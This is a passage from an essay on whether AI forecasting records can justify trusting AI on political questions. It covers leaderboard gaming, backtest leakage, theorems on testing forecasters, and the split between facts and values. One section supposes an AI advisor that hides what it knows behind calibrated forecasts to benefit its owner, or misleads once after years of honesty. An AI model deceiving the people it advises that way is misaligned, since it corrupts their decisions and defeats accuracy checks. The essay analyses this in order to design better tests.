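The main obstacle is getting enough human forecasts. ForecastBench produces 1,800 questions in about two months, but superforecasters would have to answer them too, preferably in teams and with time to update their forecasts. Good Judgment has proposed an open contest like this, with questions chosen by public and private decision makers. Most of those questions would have to be political to show that AI is superior in politics.

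## How track records can mislead

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still produce a perfect forecasting record. In a well-known fraud, a swindler writes to 1,024 people about a share price. Half the letters predict a rise that week and half a fall. The next week the swindler writes only to the 512 people who got the correct prediction, and again splits them in half. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row.

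Someone who receives ten correct yes-or-no predictions in a row from a swindler may work out that a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and hand over their savings. The calculation is right for a guesser who makes one series of predictions, but the swindler sent a different series to each of 1,024 people, covering every possible combination, so one was certain to be entirely correct. Showing the successes from a larger set of attempts and hiding the rest is called selective disclosure. An AI developer could do the same by running 1,024 versions of a forecasting system and publishing only the best record.

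### The best of many entries

Picking out the top scorer can mislead people even if nobody cheats. If 100 equally skilled systems enter a contest and luck affects each score independently, the winner's score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors better than the group's average. With a standard error of 0.015 on the Brier scale, the winner will look about 0.038 better than it is, which is nearly four times the advantage that teamwork might give superforecasters. The effect is smaller if the systems make similar forecasts, because they then tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

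Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks that 173 AI models had taken. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and checked how much better the winner did on that sample than on the full test. From this they estimated that the leading score, 79.2%, was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

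The usual way to keep luck from inflating the winner's score is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another, as Metaculus did with its team of bots. Otherwise, outsiders can correct for luck only if they know how many entries there were, and developers often don't tell them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) is a study of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers is better. The researchers found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of a second try, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. That gap is within the margin of error, but a company that could publish only the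 higher score would gain four places by luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many versions of a model a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. This helps readers judge a lead when nobody outside the company knows how many versions it tried. The number depends on how similar the versions are. In their examples, 27 versions of one model provided as many chances for a lucky high score as 5 to 19 unrelated models would. On one public leaderboard, however, 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were not significant even if each company had tried only one version.

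Forecasting contests can also reward gambling, because a single event can decide many of the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about US policy that depend on who wins the next presidential election. Suppose the candidates are evenly matched, and each of 50 policies has a 90% chance of passing if one of them wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes that the first candidate will win answers 90% every time, and scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not. The gambler does much worse on average but beats every honest forecaster half the time.

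A developer who enters two systems, one betting on each candidate, is certain to own one that looks very accurate. The stock-tip fraud works the same way, by sending opposite predictions to different people. Paleka and colleagues don't claim that current systems gamble like this, but they recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the result. It would also help to know who owns each entry. Dominus lists several anonymous entries among ForecastBench's top 30, with code names such as red-lizard and blue-turtle, and outsiders can't tell from the names whether any share an owner.

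### Forecasts of the past

A live political record takes months or years to build, while a backtest can be done in an afternoon. The tester asks a system about past events as if it were still 2023, for example, and scores the answers immediately. But the system's training data may include the outcomes. Telling the system to ignore later information does not work because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out, models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the assumed date.

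Paleka and colleagues describe less obvious leaks. In 2021 someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A system given this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been scored until 2026, when she would have turned 100. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest, and 10% in another, could be worked out in a similar way.

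Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Even a small leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026) work this out for the Brier score in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the original. For example, suppose that without a leak a system would have given 30% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.49. If a faint memory of the news moves it halfway to certainty, it forecasts 65% and scores about 0.12, so the leak has removed three-quarters of the penalty.

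Auditors usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using only events that the models could not have memorised because they happened after training. Four of the five still failed. Models know more about the world near the end of their training, so their forecasts get worse for events further past that point, which looks just like a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data from the backtest alone can distinguish this decline from a leak. An auditor also needs a comparison, such as a similar model that could not have seen the outcomes.

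They tested their own methods by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on news-style documents about the same events, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes. With 64 such documents per question, that copy's Brier score was 0.063 better than the other's. A single document improved the score by about 0.01, and a genuine lead of that size could take well over a thousand questions to confirm.

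The methods detected signs of a leak in the commercial model GPT-5.5, whose advantage over related models fell by 0.078 at the date its training data ended. They detected no significant leakage in five other commercial models that had looked suspicious, but could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing models on events that happened after their training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) did this with the Middle East war that began in February 2026, giving models only the news available at each of 11 moments in the war's first days. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politically ambiguous situations with many actors. But the study had only 42 questions with checkable answers, and a developer who wants thousands will be tempted to use older events.

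### Easy questions and copied prices

Live forecasts can also make a poor forecaster look good if the questions are easy. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of 1,000 unlikely events, 20 of which happen, has a Brier score of about 0.02 (lower is better), whereas superforecasters score about 0.097 on ForecastBench. That person could also advertise having been on the right side of 50% in 98% of cases, even though they could have found the 2% figure in a reference book.

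Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes this illusion, but the result still depends on which questions are chosen. According to Dominus, the market price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions, so forecasters had little room to improve on it.

Copying is harder to rule out, because a system that only repeated the market prices shown on ForecastBench would look like a good forecaster. In August 2026 Dominus compared 527 entrants with the market prices they were given. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the prices, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entrants.

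The correction matters because, with 527 comparisons, some results are likely to look significant by chance. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the entrants could plausibly be exactly as good as the price. If all of them were, about two would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Only two entrants did pass it, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus did the analysis, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction. There is then fairly good evidence that each beats the price (p-values of 0.004 and 0.017).

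ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the market price. Without it they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by simply repeating the price. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. But such a forecast gives a layperson no reason to think that the system adds any information to the market price.

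### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

These problems all come from missing or misleading information about how the record was made. Economists and statisticians have also asked whether a test could identify a real expert from a complete and honest record. Often it cannot when the forecaster is tested alone.

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain every evening, and a tester who knows nothing about the weather records the forecasts and what happened. The obvious test is calibration, which the tester can measure with C, the part of the Brier score that penalises poor calibration. C is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

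Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring the calibration score C as close to 0 as they like, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random. Otherwise, an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, making every forecast badly wrong.

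*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between Nature and the forecaster. Nature chooses the weather to make C large, and the forecaster tries to keep it small.

1. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Over a long enough period, C would be tiny.
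2. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to games like this, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a player can keep the loss small after learning the opponent's strategy, then some random way of playing keeps it equally small without learning it.
3. The forecaster therefore has one strategy that keeps C small on average against every possible sequence of weather.

One such strategy uses only the forecaster's own record. The forecaster finds two neighbouring probabilities, such as 40% and 41%, where it has rained more than 40% of the time after the 40% forecasts and less than 41% of the time after the 41% forecasts. It then picks one of the two at random. Whether or not it rains, the result will tend to bring the record closer to the stated probabilities. A chart showing that a system's 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time is therefore weak evidence that the system has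 any information about the events it forecasts.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever those are. If such a test passes that forecaster at least 95% of the time, then an ignorant forecaster also has a strategy that passes at least 95% of the time, on any sequence of events. The proof again uses a game. Anyone who knew Nature's strategy could pass by announcing the true probabilities, so by a version of the minimax theorem, some random strategy passes without that knowledge.

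In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass a test with no time limit, provided that any decision to fail a forecaster depends only on the forecasts and outcomes up to that point.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help, since the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests it might be. But the results rest on other assumptions, and a tester who can drop one of them may be able to catch an ignorant forecaster:

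- The tester knows nothing about how the events arise. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, construct a test that works if the order of the events makes no difference to their probability. Political events rarely fit this description, because one war or election changes the chances of the next.
- The forecaster announces only the next forecast. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass, but tests of this type require a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible course of events.
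- The forecaster has unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could fool only by solving very hard computational problems.
- The tester judges one forecaster at a time.

### Comparing rivals

The last assumption is the easiest to drop. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises two methods of comparing forecasters, both published in 2008. In the table's invented example, an informed forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, and an ignorant forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain.

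| Days | Informed forecaster | Ignorant forecaster | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| 50 | 20% | 50% | 10 |

An informed forecaster and an ignorant one can both be perfectly calibrated. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster separately for every combination of forecasts. If it rains on 80% of the days when the informed forecaster says 80% and the ignorant one says 50%, the ignorant one fails. They proved that an informed forecaster always passes this test, whatever the others do, and that an ignorant one who competes with an informed one fails for all but a very small set of the processes that might generate the weather.

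Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compared two forecasters by the probability each had given to what happened. On 80 days the informed forecaster gave the actual outcome 80% and the ignorant one gave it 50%, a ratio of 1.6. On the other 20 days the informed forecaster gave it 20%, so the ratio was 0.4. Multiplying all 100 ratios gives 1.6⁸⁰ × 0.4²⁰, or more than 200 million to one in favour of the informed forecaster.

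These results are good news for anyone who wants to show that an AI system is superhuman, since the right test of that claim is already a contest with the best human forecasters. The contest still needs many questions, because real differences in skill are much smaller than those in the table. The system's forecasts must also differ from the humans' forecasts. If either side copies the other, no comparison can tell them apart. Winning doesn't prove that the winner is any good, since one ignorant forecaster can beat another.

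### How to keep an honest record

The person who received ten correct stock tips could have exposed the swindler by asking for ten more before paying. A guesser would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. For the same reason, a developer does no harm by testing hundreds of versions in private, as long as it then chooses one and publishes all of that version's forecasts on new questions.

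Publishing dated forecasts before the outcomes are known prevents backtest leaks and later editing, but it lets rivals copy them. Cryptography can solve that problem. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a public contest for AI forecasters that works as follows:

1. The forecaster combines its forecasts with a long secret random number and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It publishes the code before the deadline.
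2. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts and the secret number.
3. Anyone can run the same function on them and check that it produces the same code.

Each forecast is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so without the secret number, a rival could work out the forecast on a single question by trying every possibility until one matched the code.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that nobody can falsify the resulting record or report it selectively. This holds for a single account, but anyone with an address on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network can take part. A swindler could open 1,024 accounts, make different forecasts from each, and later advertise only the best account. To prevent this, organisers would need to know who owns each account and publish every account's results. Singh and colleagues similarly ask Chatbot Arena to stop companies from withdrawing scores and to limit how many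 private versions each company can test at once, for example to three.

Someone other than the developer should also choose the questions. Even a neutral organiser can choose questions that don't suit a particular purpose. Of the 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench set that Paleka and colleagues describe, 335 were about politics and government, while 3,220 came from one database of armed conflict and followed a few fixed templates. A contest meant to convince voters could let supporters of rival parties each choose half the questions.

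Money is another possible safeguard. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on what happens. Under some conditions, a real expert who can still gather information will accept a contract that a charlatan would refuse. But a large AI company might accept a contract it expected to lose money on if the publicity were worth more than the loss.

Laypeople do not have to check any of this themselves if the forecasts are public and the system's critics can check them. But the record applies only to the version of the system that made the forecasts. Political questions can take months to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced that version. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one available to the public.

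### Whether an accurate system will be honest

A record of accuracy cannot show that a system will be honest when people rely on it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses an expert who knows more than the listener and gains from influencing the listener's decisions. The expert can pass a calibration test while hiding part of what they know.

Suppose a government funds any project with at least a 70% chance of success, and takes advice from an AI system whose owner profits from every project funded. Half of the projects have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance, and the system can identify which are which. If it reports 70% for every project, its calibration is perfect, because 70% of them succeed. But the government funds them all, including the half it would have rejected had it known their chance was only 50%.

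These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21, while honest ones would have scored 0.17. A rival who could tell the good projects from the bad would show that a better score was possible. But if the system is better than every human, there may be no such rival, and 0.21 could be the best score anyone has achieved.

A system could also give honest forecasts for years and then mislead people once, about whether to go to war. One completely wrong forecast among 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the average Brier score, far too little for anyone to notice.

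## Which political disputes can be settled by checking

A forecasting record covers only questions whose answers people can eventually look up, and political disputes are seldom about those alone. To find out how much of a dispute a record covers, people have to divide the dispute into separate questions and see which ones could have been scored. The minimum wage dispute divides clearly into an event, a causal effect and a value judgment, but other disputes are harder to divide.

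### Four hard cases

Whether a tax cut raised growth is a factual question, but, as with the minimum wage, nobody can look up the answer, because published figures don't show what would have happened without the change. People also have to agree on whether growth means total output or output per person, since a cut that attracts immigrants could raise the first and lower the second. Once they agree, the answer no longer depends on values.

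It is less clear that checking can settle whether a war was a mistake, because "mistake" has two meanings. It can mean that the war turned out worse than the alternative, or that the leaders decided badly given what they knew. A government with good reason to expect a 90% chance of success may have decided sensibly and still lost. Old forecasts could help in judging the decision, by showing what a well-calibrated forecaster thought at the time. Judging the outcome requires guessing what would have happened without the war, and then weighing, say, 20,000 deaths against another country's independence. Two historians could agree on every fact, including what would have happened without the war, and still disagree about that comparison.

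Whether a border policy is cruel is harder to divide into facts and judgments. Anyone with access to the records can check how many children were separated from their parents and for how long. But "cruel" describes and condemns at once. Philosophers call such words "thick", as opposed to "thin" words like "bad", which condemn without describing much. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought people could split a thick word into a description and a judgment. "Cruel" might then mean "knowingly causes severe suffering", which people can roughly check, plus "and that is wrong".

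Describing cruelty as knowingly causing severe suffering would wrongly include surgeons who operated before anaesthetics. Adding "without a good enough reason" excludes them, but it puts a value judgment back into the description. The philosopher John McDowell argued that people who didn't grasp the point of condemning cruelty could not work out which new cases the word applies to. If one person says that separating families is justified because it deters dangerous crossings, and another says that no deterrent could justify it, further facts about the children won't settle whether the policy is cruel. Evidence that the policy deters nobody might settle it, if the first person had no other defence of the policy.

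An AI system might predict very accurately which voters will call a policy cruel. A survey could confirm those predictions, but it would show only that the system has learned how people use the word.

"Fair" is a thick word too, but people can sometimes agree in advance on how to apply it. Election observers can check whether the count matches the paper ballots and how many eligible voters were turned away. If the losing side alleges ballot stuffing, both sides mean the same thing by "fair" and a recount may settle the matter. If a party wins 55% of the seats with 48% of the votes, supporters of proportional representation will call the result unfair and defenders of local constituencies won't, even though nobody disputes the numbers.

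The same word can therefore appear in both checkable and evaluative disputes. A practical test for telling them apart is to ask both sides, before anyone checks the facts, what finding would change their minds. If they name the same finding, checking can settle the dispute.

### Why a total score needs weights

In the earlier example, raising the minimum wage to $15 would give workers an extra $200 million a year in all and cost 3,000 people their jobs. Suppose that a smaller rise, to $13.50, would bring workers $60 million and cost 500 jobs. The larger rise is better for pay and the smaller one is better for jobs. To give each policy a total score, someone has to decide how much extra pay would make up for one lost job:

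Score = extra pay − (weight × jobs lost)

The table shows the scores for three possible weights. Making no change always scores zero.

| Weight on each lost job | Rise to $15 | Rise to $13.50 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $110 million | $45 million | Rise to $15 |
| $80,000 | −$40 million | $20 million | Rise to $13.50 |
| $150,000 | −$250 million | −$15 million | No change |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but each option ranks first under one of the weights. The ranking of the two rises reverses at a weight of $56,000 per job. An economist could estimate how much income the average person loses with a job, but the weight also depends on how much worse it is for one person to lose a livelihood than for many people to miss a modest raise. People who disagree about the minimum wage often disagree about how to make that comparison.

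Weighting every measure equally still involves a judgment about how much a job is worth. Suppose a tester rates the options from 0 to 100 on each measure, with 100 for the best option and 0 for the worst, and averages the scores. The $13.50 wage wins with 57 points, and the other two options get 50 each. Equal weighting here means valuing each job at about $67,000, because the whole range of pay gains ($200 million) counts as much as the whole range of job losses (3,000).

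The hidden weight also changes with the list of options. Adding a $20 wage that would bring workers $400 million and eliminate 10,000 jobs lowers the weight to $40,000. The $15 wage now beats the $13.50 wage by 60 points to 55, even though nobody has learned anything new about either and the $20 wage ties for last. Official budget estimates also contain value choices that are easy to miss.

Checking can still settle some mixed questions. If one policy is better on every measure that anyone cares about, the weights make no difference. Voters with different weights can also agree on a policy. A voter with a weight of $60,000 and another with a weight of $100,000 both prefer the $13.50 wage. If good evidence showed that the $15 wage would eliminate only 1,000 jobs instead of 3,000, it would be the better choice under all three weights in the table, and people with very different values would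 have reason to support it. How often checking can settle real political disputes in this way depends on whether people mostly disagree about facts or about weights.

### What people disagree about

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disagreements about economic policy come mainly from different predictions about its effects. In the case of the minimum wage, one of his examples, he thought both sides wanted people to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would help.

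*Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997) tested this view with a survey of 134 economists at leading American universities. The economists rated 13 policy proposals in their own fields from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). They also estimated relevant quantities, such as the effect of the minimum wage on teenage employment, and answered general questions about values, such as how to balance efficiency against equality.

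The respondents disagreed about policy almost as much as if they had spread their answers evenly over the whole scale. At least three-quarters of them took the same side on only one proposal, a higher petrol tax. Their positions usually followed their values more closely than their estimates or party. This suggests that much of the disagreement would have remained even if a perfect forecaster had corrected all their estimates.

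The result is weaker than it looks. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about values could also be described as questions about general policy preferences, and it would be unsurprising if people who favour redistribution in general also favoured higher welfare payments. The economists' estimates were also uncertain, and random error in them would hide part of their influence on policy views. Many of the economists were overconfident too, because the ranges they thought were 95% likely to contain the true value left out even their colleagues' average estimate.

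In a small experiment within the survey, half of the labour economists answered the factual questions before the policy questions, and the other half answered them afterwards. The order made a significant difference to only one policy answer. Those who answered the factual questions first were less willing to increase welfare payments. But reminding experts of what they already believe is a much weaker intervention than giving them new information.

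Experiments that give ordinary people new information have had mixed results. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, found that Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and telling them the true number hardly changes their views on immigration. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, found that information about inequality made people more concerned about it but only slightly changed which taxes they supported. The one large exception was support for the estate tax, which doubled when people learned how few families pay it.

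In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth (2020) report that Americans became more supportive of immigration when told about research which found that a large wave of immigration had not harmed local workers. A plausible explanation for the difference is that most people never based their view on the number of immigrants, whereas some based theirs partly on the fear of losing wages. The experiments on AI persuasion also suggest that factual claims matter, since making plenty of them was the most effective strategy, even though many were false.

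Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, defends a view close to Friedman's in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that disputes that seem purely about values have regularly included false factual claims. For example, opponents of letting women into various professions predicted that society would suffer, and defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. Shulman expects better knowledge to change many present-day values in the same way. But his examples come from disputes that one side has decisively lost, and facts may have mattered most in those disputes.

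Each reading is probably right about some disputes. Better forecasts could change many people's minds about how immigration affects wages, but hardly anyone's about whether a country has a right to close its borders. Values can also shape factual beliefs, in which case someone who accepts a correction may find another reason to support the same policy.

### The transfer argument

Laypeople can't check most of the factual claims in political disputes, and they are even less able to check the values. Defenders of AI advice therefore usually argue that a method that has proved reliable on questions people can check deserves trust on the ones they can't.

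Galileo faced a similar problem in 1610, when he had to convince people that the points of light he saw near Jupiter through his telescope were moons and not flaws in the instrument. Philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Real Realism* uses this case to defend belief in things nobody can observe directly. Galileo pointed the telescope at distant buildings, and anyone who doubted what it showed could walk over and look. He also argued that the heavens were less different from the earth than people assumed.

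Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, sets out the argument in steps and adds the third one:

1. The method gives correct answers wherever people can check them independently, right up to the blurred edge of what they can check.
2. The reasons people have for expecting it to fail beyond that edge are mistaken.
3. There is a positive reason to expect it to succeed there.

The third step matters because there may be reasons for failure that we don't know about. This step is easy for a telescope, since its glass bends light in the same way whether it points at a church tower or at Jupiter. Magnus doubts that anything similar holds for scientific theories, which are not made of the same stuff as each other. An AI system seems closer to the telescope because the same program answers every question, but that doesn't guarantee equal competence on every question, just as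 a chess champion may give bad marriage advice.

In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden is optimistic about finding ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and applying them to questions without known answers, as in much of philosophy. One of his examples is an AI system trained to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Developers could test it on settled questions and, if it worked, use it to warn people about the same kinds of argument in a moral debate.

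Finnveden's plan for forecasting, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), comes closest to supplying the third step. Because there is far too little data to train a system on forecasts more than a year ahead, he would use forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of reasoning work, and then apply the lessons to longer ones. People should be able to understand these lessons. If arguments from analogy usually fail over six months, there is some reason to distrust them over 20 years. But if a 100,000-word set of instructions improves the scores for reasons nobody understands, there is no way to tell whether it will keep working.

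Shulman would also test the rules of reasoning themselves. One rule might be to ask whether evidence would seem as strong if it favoured the other party, and another might be to publish a hypothesis before collecting the data. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when others repeat them, while studies that journals accepted on the basis of a published plan have done much better. He wants a short list of rules, so that nobody can build their preferred answers into it. Developers would then train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until the system failed.

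### How far reliability carries over

One reason for doubt is that developers train systems differently on questions without a known answer. A program can check the solution to an equation, but *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that success on open-ended tasks is often ambiguous and has several aspects that no single test measures. Developers therefore often reward answers that people prefer. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that this can produce systems that are good at persuading people instead of finding the truth, since people are bad at telling whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying.

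Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how much training on mathematics improves a model's conversation, and vice versa. They trained one copy of a small language model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and another on ordinary conversation, with a separate model scoring the replies by what people tend to prefer. In a test of open-ended conversation, the model won 4% of comparisons with a rival's answers before either kind of training, 30% after training on mathematics, and 61% after training on conversation. Both copies improved about equally at mathematics.

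Skill on checkable questions therefore carried over, but the improvement was less than half of what direct training could achieve. The test also can't show whether the model's judgment improved, because the winner of each comparison was the answer another AI model preferred.

Judging research proposals is closer to political judgment, because people have to weigh several merits without knowing how the project will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. It estimates that another researcher would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model did so 60% of the time, and two models that were among the best at practical tasks performed near chance. This suggests that reliability on checkable work doesn't automatically carry over to this kind of judgment.

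With so few pairs, even 60% could be luck. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had little chance to think. Because the answer key is made of the researchers' preferences, it can't be used to identify judgment better than theirs.

A developer in a forecasting contest also has an incentive to be accurate, because bad forecasts lower its score, whereas on questions that nobody can score it gains by being believed. In Forethought's 2024 article, Finnveden suggests having a team deliberately make an AI system that misleads people as subtly as possible about medium-range forecasts, and seeing whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, they should assume that a dishonest system could also mislead them about longer-range forecasts.

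Shulman proposes letting rival parties build or audit their own AI systems. Geologists of every religion agree on roughly how old the dinosaurs are, and if systems built by the left and the right agreed similarly, a layperson could take that as a sign that neither side had rigged the answer. The systems could still share mistakes if they learned from the same text, as current models do.

Whether checking can settle a political dispute depends mostly on the kind of question. A forecast for 2050 is the same kind of claim as a forecast for next month, and testers can measure how accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Forecasts of border changes, for example, became gradually less accurate between 5 and 25 years ahead. This resembles Galileo's case, because people can test the method at the limit of what they can verify themselves. Causal claims are further from what people can verify, because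 waiting alone doesn't settle them, but they have true answers that a good forecaster might know.

The transfer argument can support trusting the system about the number of jobs, including in cases where laypeople could never count them. It does not extend to how much weight a lost job should get, because no series of ever harder factual questions leads up to that judgment on which the method could be tested. A system with an excellent record might still weigh jobs against pay more wisely than most people, if value judgments can be expert at all, but its record would not show that it did.

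### Forecasts for voters

Scott Alexander's proposal in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) keeps to factual questions. He argues that an AI system should describe what the world might look like under each candidate, for example J. D. Vance and Gavin Newsom, and help the voter decide which world is better, rather than tell people how to vote. If the system predicted a recession under one and a boom under the other, that might be enough to decide the vote. Alexander thinks this would let AI systems be useful on controversial questions without adopting the opinions of the companies that make them, because people could choose the forecasting method by its record.

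The proposal is limited to showing that an AI system can better predict the consequences of electing each candidate, and doesn't try to show that it can identify the better candidate. A track record can't fully support even that claim, because only one candidate will take office and nobody will be able to score the forecast for the other. Alexander himself doubts that success on questions such as who will win an election carries over to predicting the effects of mass immigration over several decades. His own movement is working for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, and when two AI forecasters put the chance of one at 1% and 2.2%, he decided that the question was outside their competence. He admits that this is "a bad look" for someone who expects other people to be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

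Choosing what to forecast also involves values. A description of the next four years can mention growth, deportations, abortions, carbon emissions and thousands of other things, but a voter will read only a page or two. A system that puts growth first has influenced the voter's decision. Voters could choose the measures themselves, but some of what they care about isn't a consequence in the usual sense. For example, a person may vote against a candidate for lying, whatever happens to the economy.

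Shulman suggests that voters ask the narrower question of which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own judgment. This leaves the weights to the voter, and he thinks it could change politics enormously even if only 5% of voters took the answer seriously. But it leaves out everyone else's interests unless the voter includes them. Alexander's version includes a conversation about which world is better, and a persuasive chatbot could use it to change the voter's weights.

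## From predicting events to predicting the effects of policies

A voter might ask an AI system what the next four years would look like under each of two candidates. The system could give a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the opposition wins an election. Or it could give a causal forecast, which predicts the difference an action would make compared with not taking it. Voters need causal forecasts, but we can test only conditional ones by waiting for the outcome, and only when the condition comes true.

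### How an accurate forecast can mislead

Alexander points out that a bad economy may help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. In that case, a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing it.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this kind of case. Before an election, the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. The table gives the chance of a recession in the year after the election.

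| Economy before the election | Government wins | Opposition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 50% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% |

Electing the opposition lowers the chance of a recession by 10 percentage points, whether or not the economy is weak. But the opposition wins mostly when the economy is weak. In 100 such elections, the opposition would win 50, 40 of them in a weak economy, and a recession would follow 21 of its 50 wins. The government would also win 50, only 10 of them in a weak economy, and a recession would follow 14.

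The correct conditional forecasts of a recession are therefore 42% if the opposition wins and 28% if the government wins. A system that gave these forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. But a voter who mistook them for the effects of each party winning would vote against the opposition, even though it makes a recession less likely.

The same confusion can affect advice to a party about whom to nominate. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI system gives the Democrats a 90% chance of winning the presidency if they nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 50% if they nominate Gavin Newsom. It may have reasoned that the party would choose a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given situation.

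Researchers who spoke to Alexander suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the table, that means comparing the two parties within a row. Ten yes-or-no facts about the situation would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but not for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

The method fails if the list leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy. It can also fail if the list includes something the election affects. For example, if the opposition would prevent recessions by cutting tariffs, comparing only futures with the same tariffs would hide that benefit of electing it.

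Some companies let users ask for a causal forecast directly. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends one tool for conditions outside the user's control and another for choices the user can make, but offering a separate tool for choices doesn't show that its answers are right.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around November 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully process the idea of a condition. Models have improved, but the researchers Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. So even if AI matches top superforecasters on ordinary questions, that doesn't show it matches them on the conditional questions needed for policy.

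### Replaying history in a game

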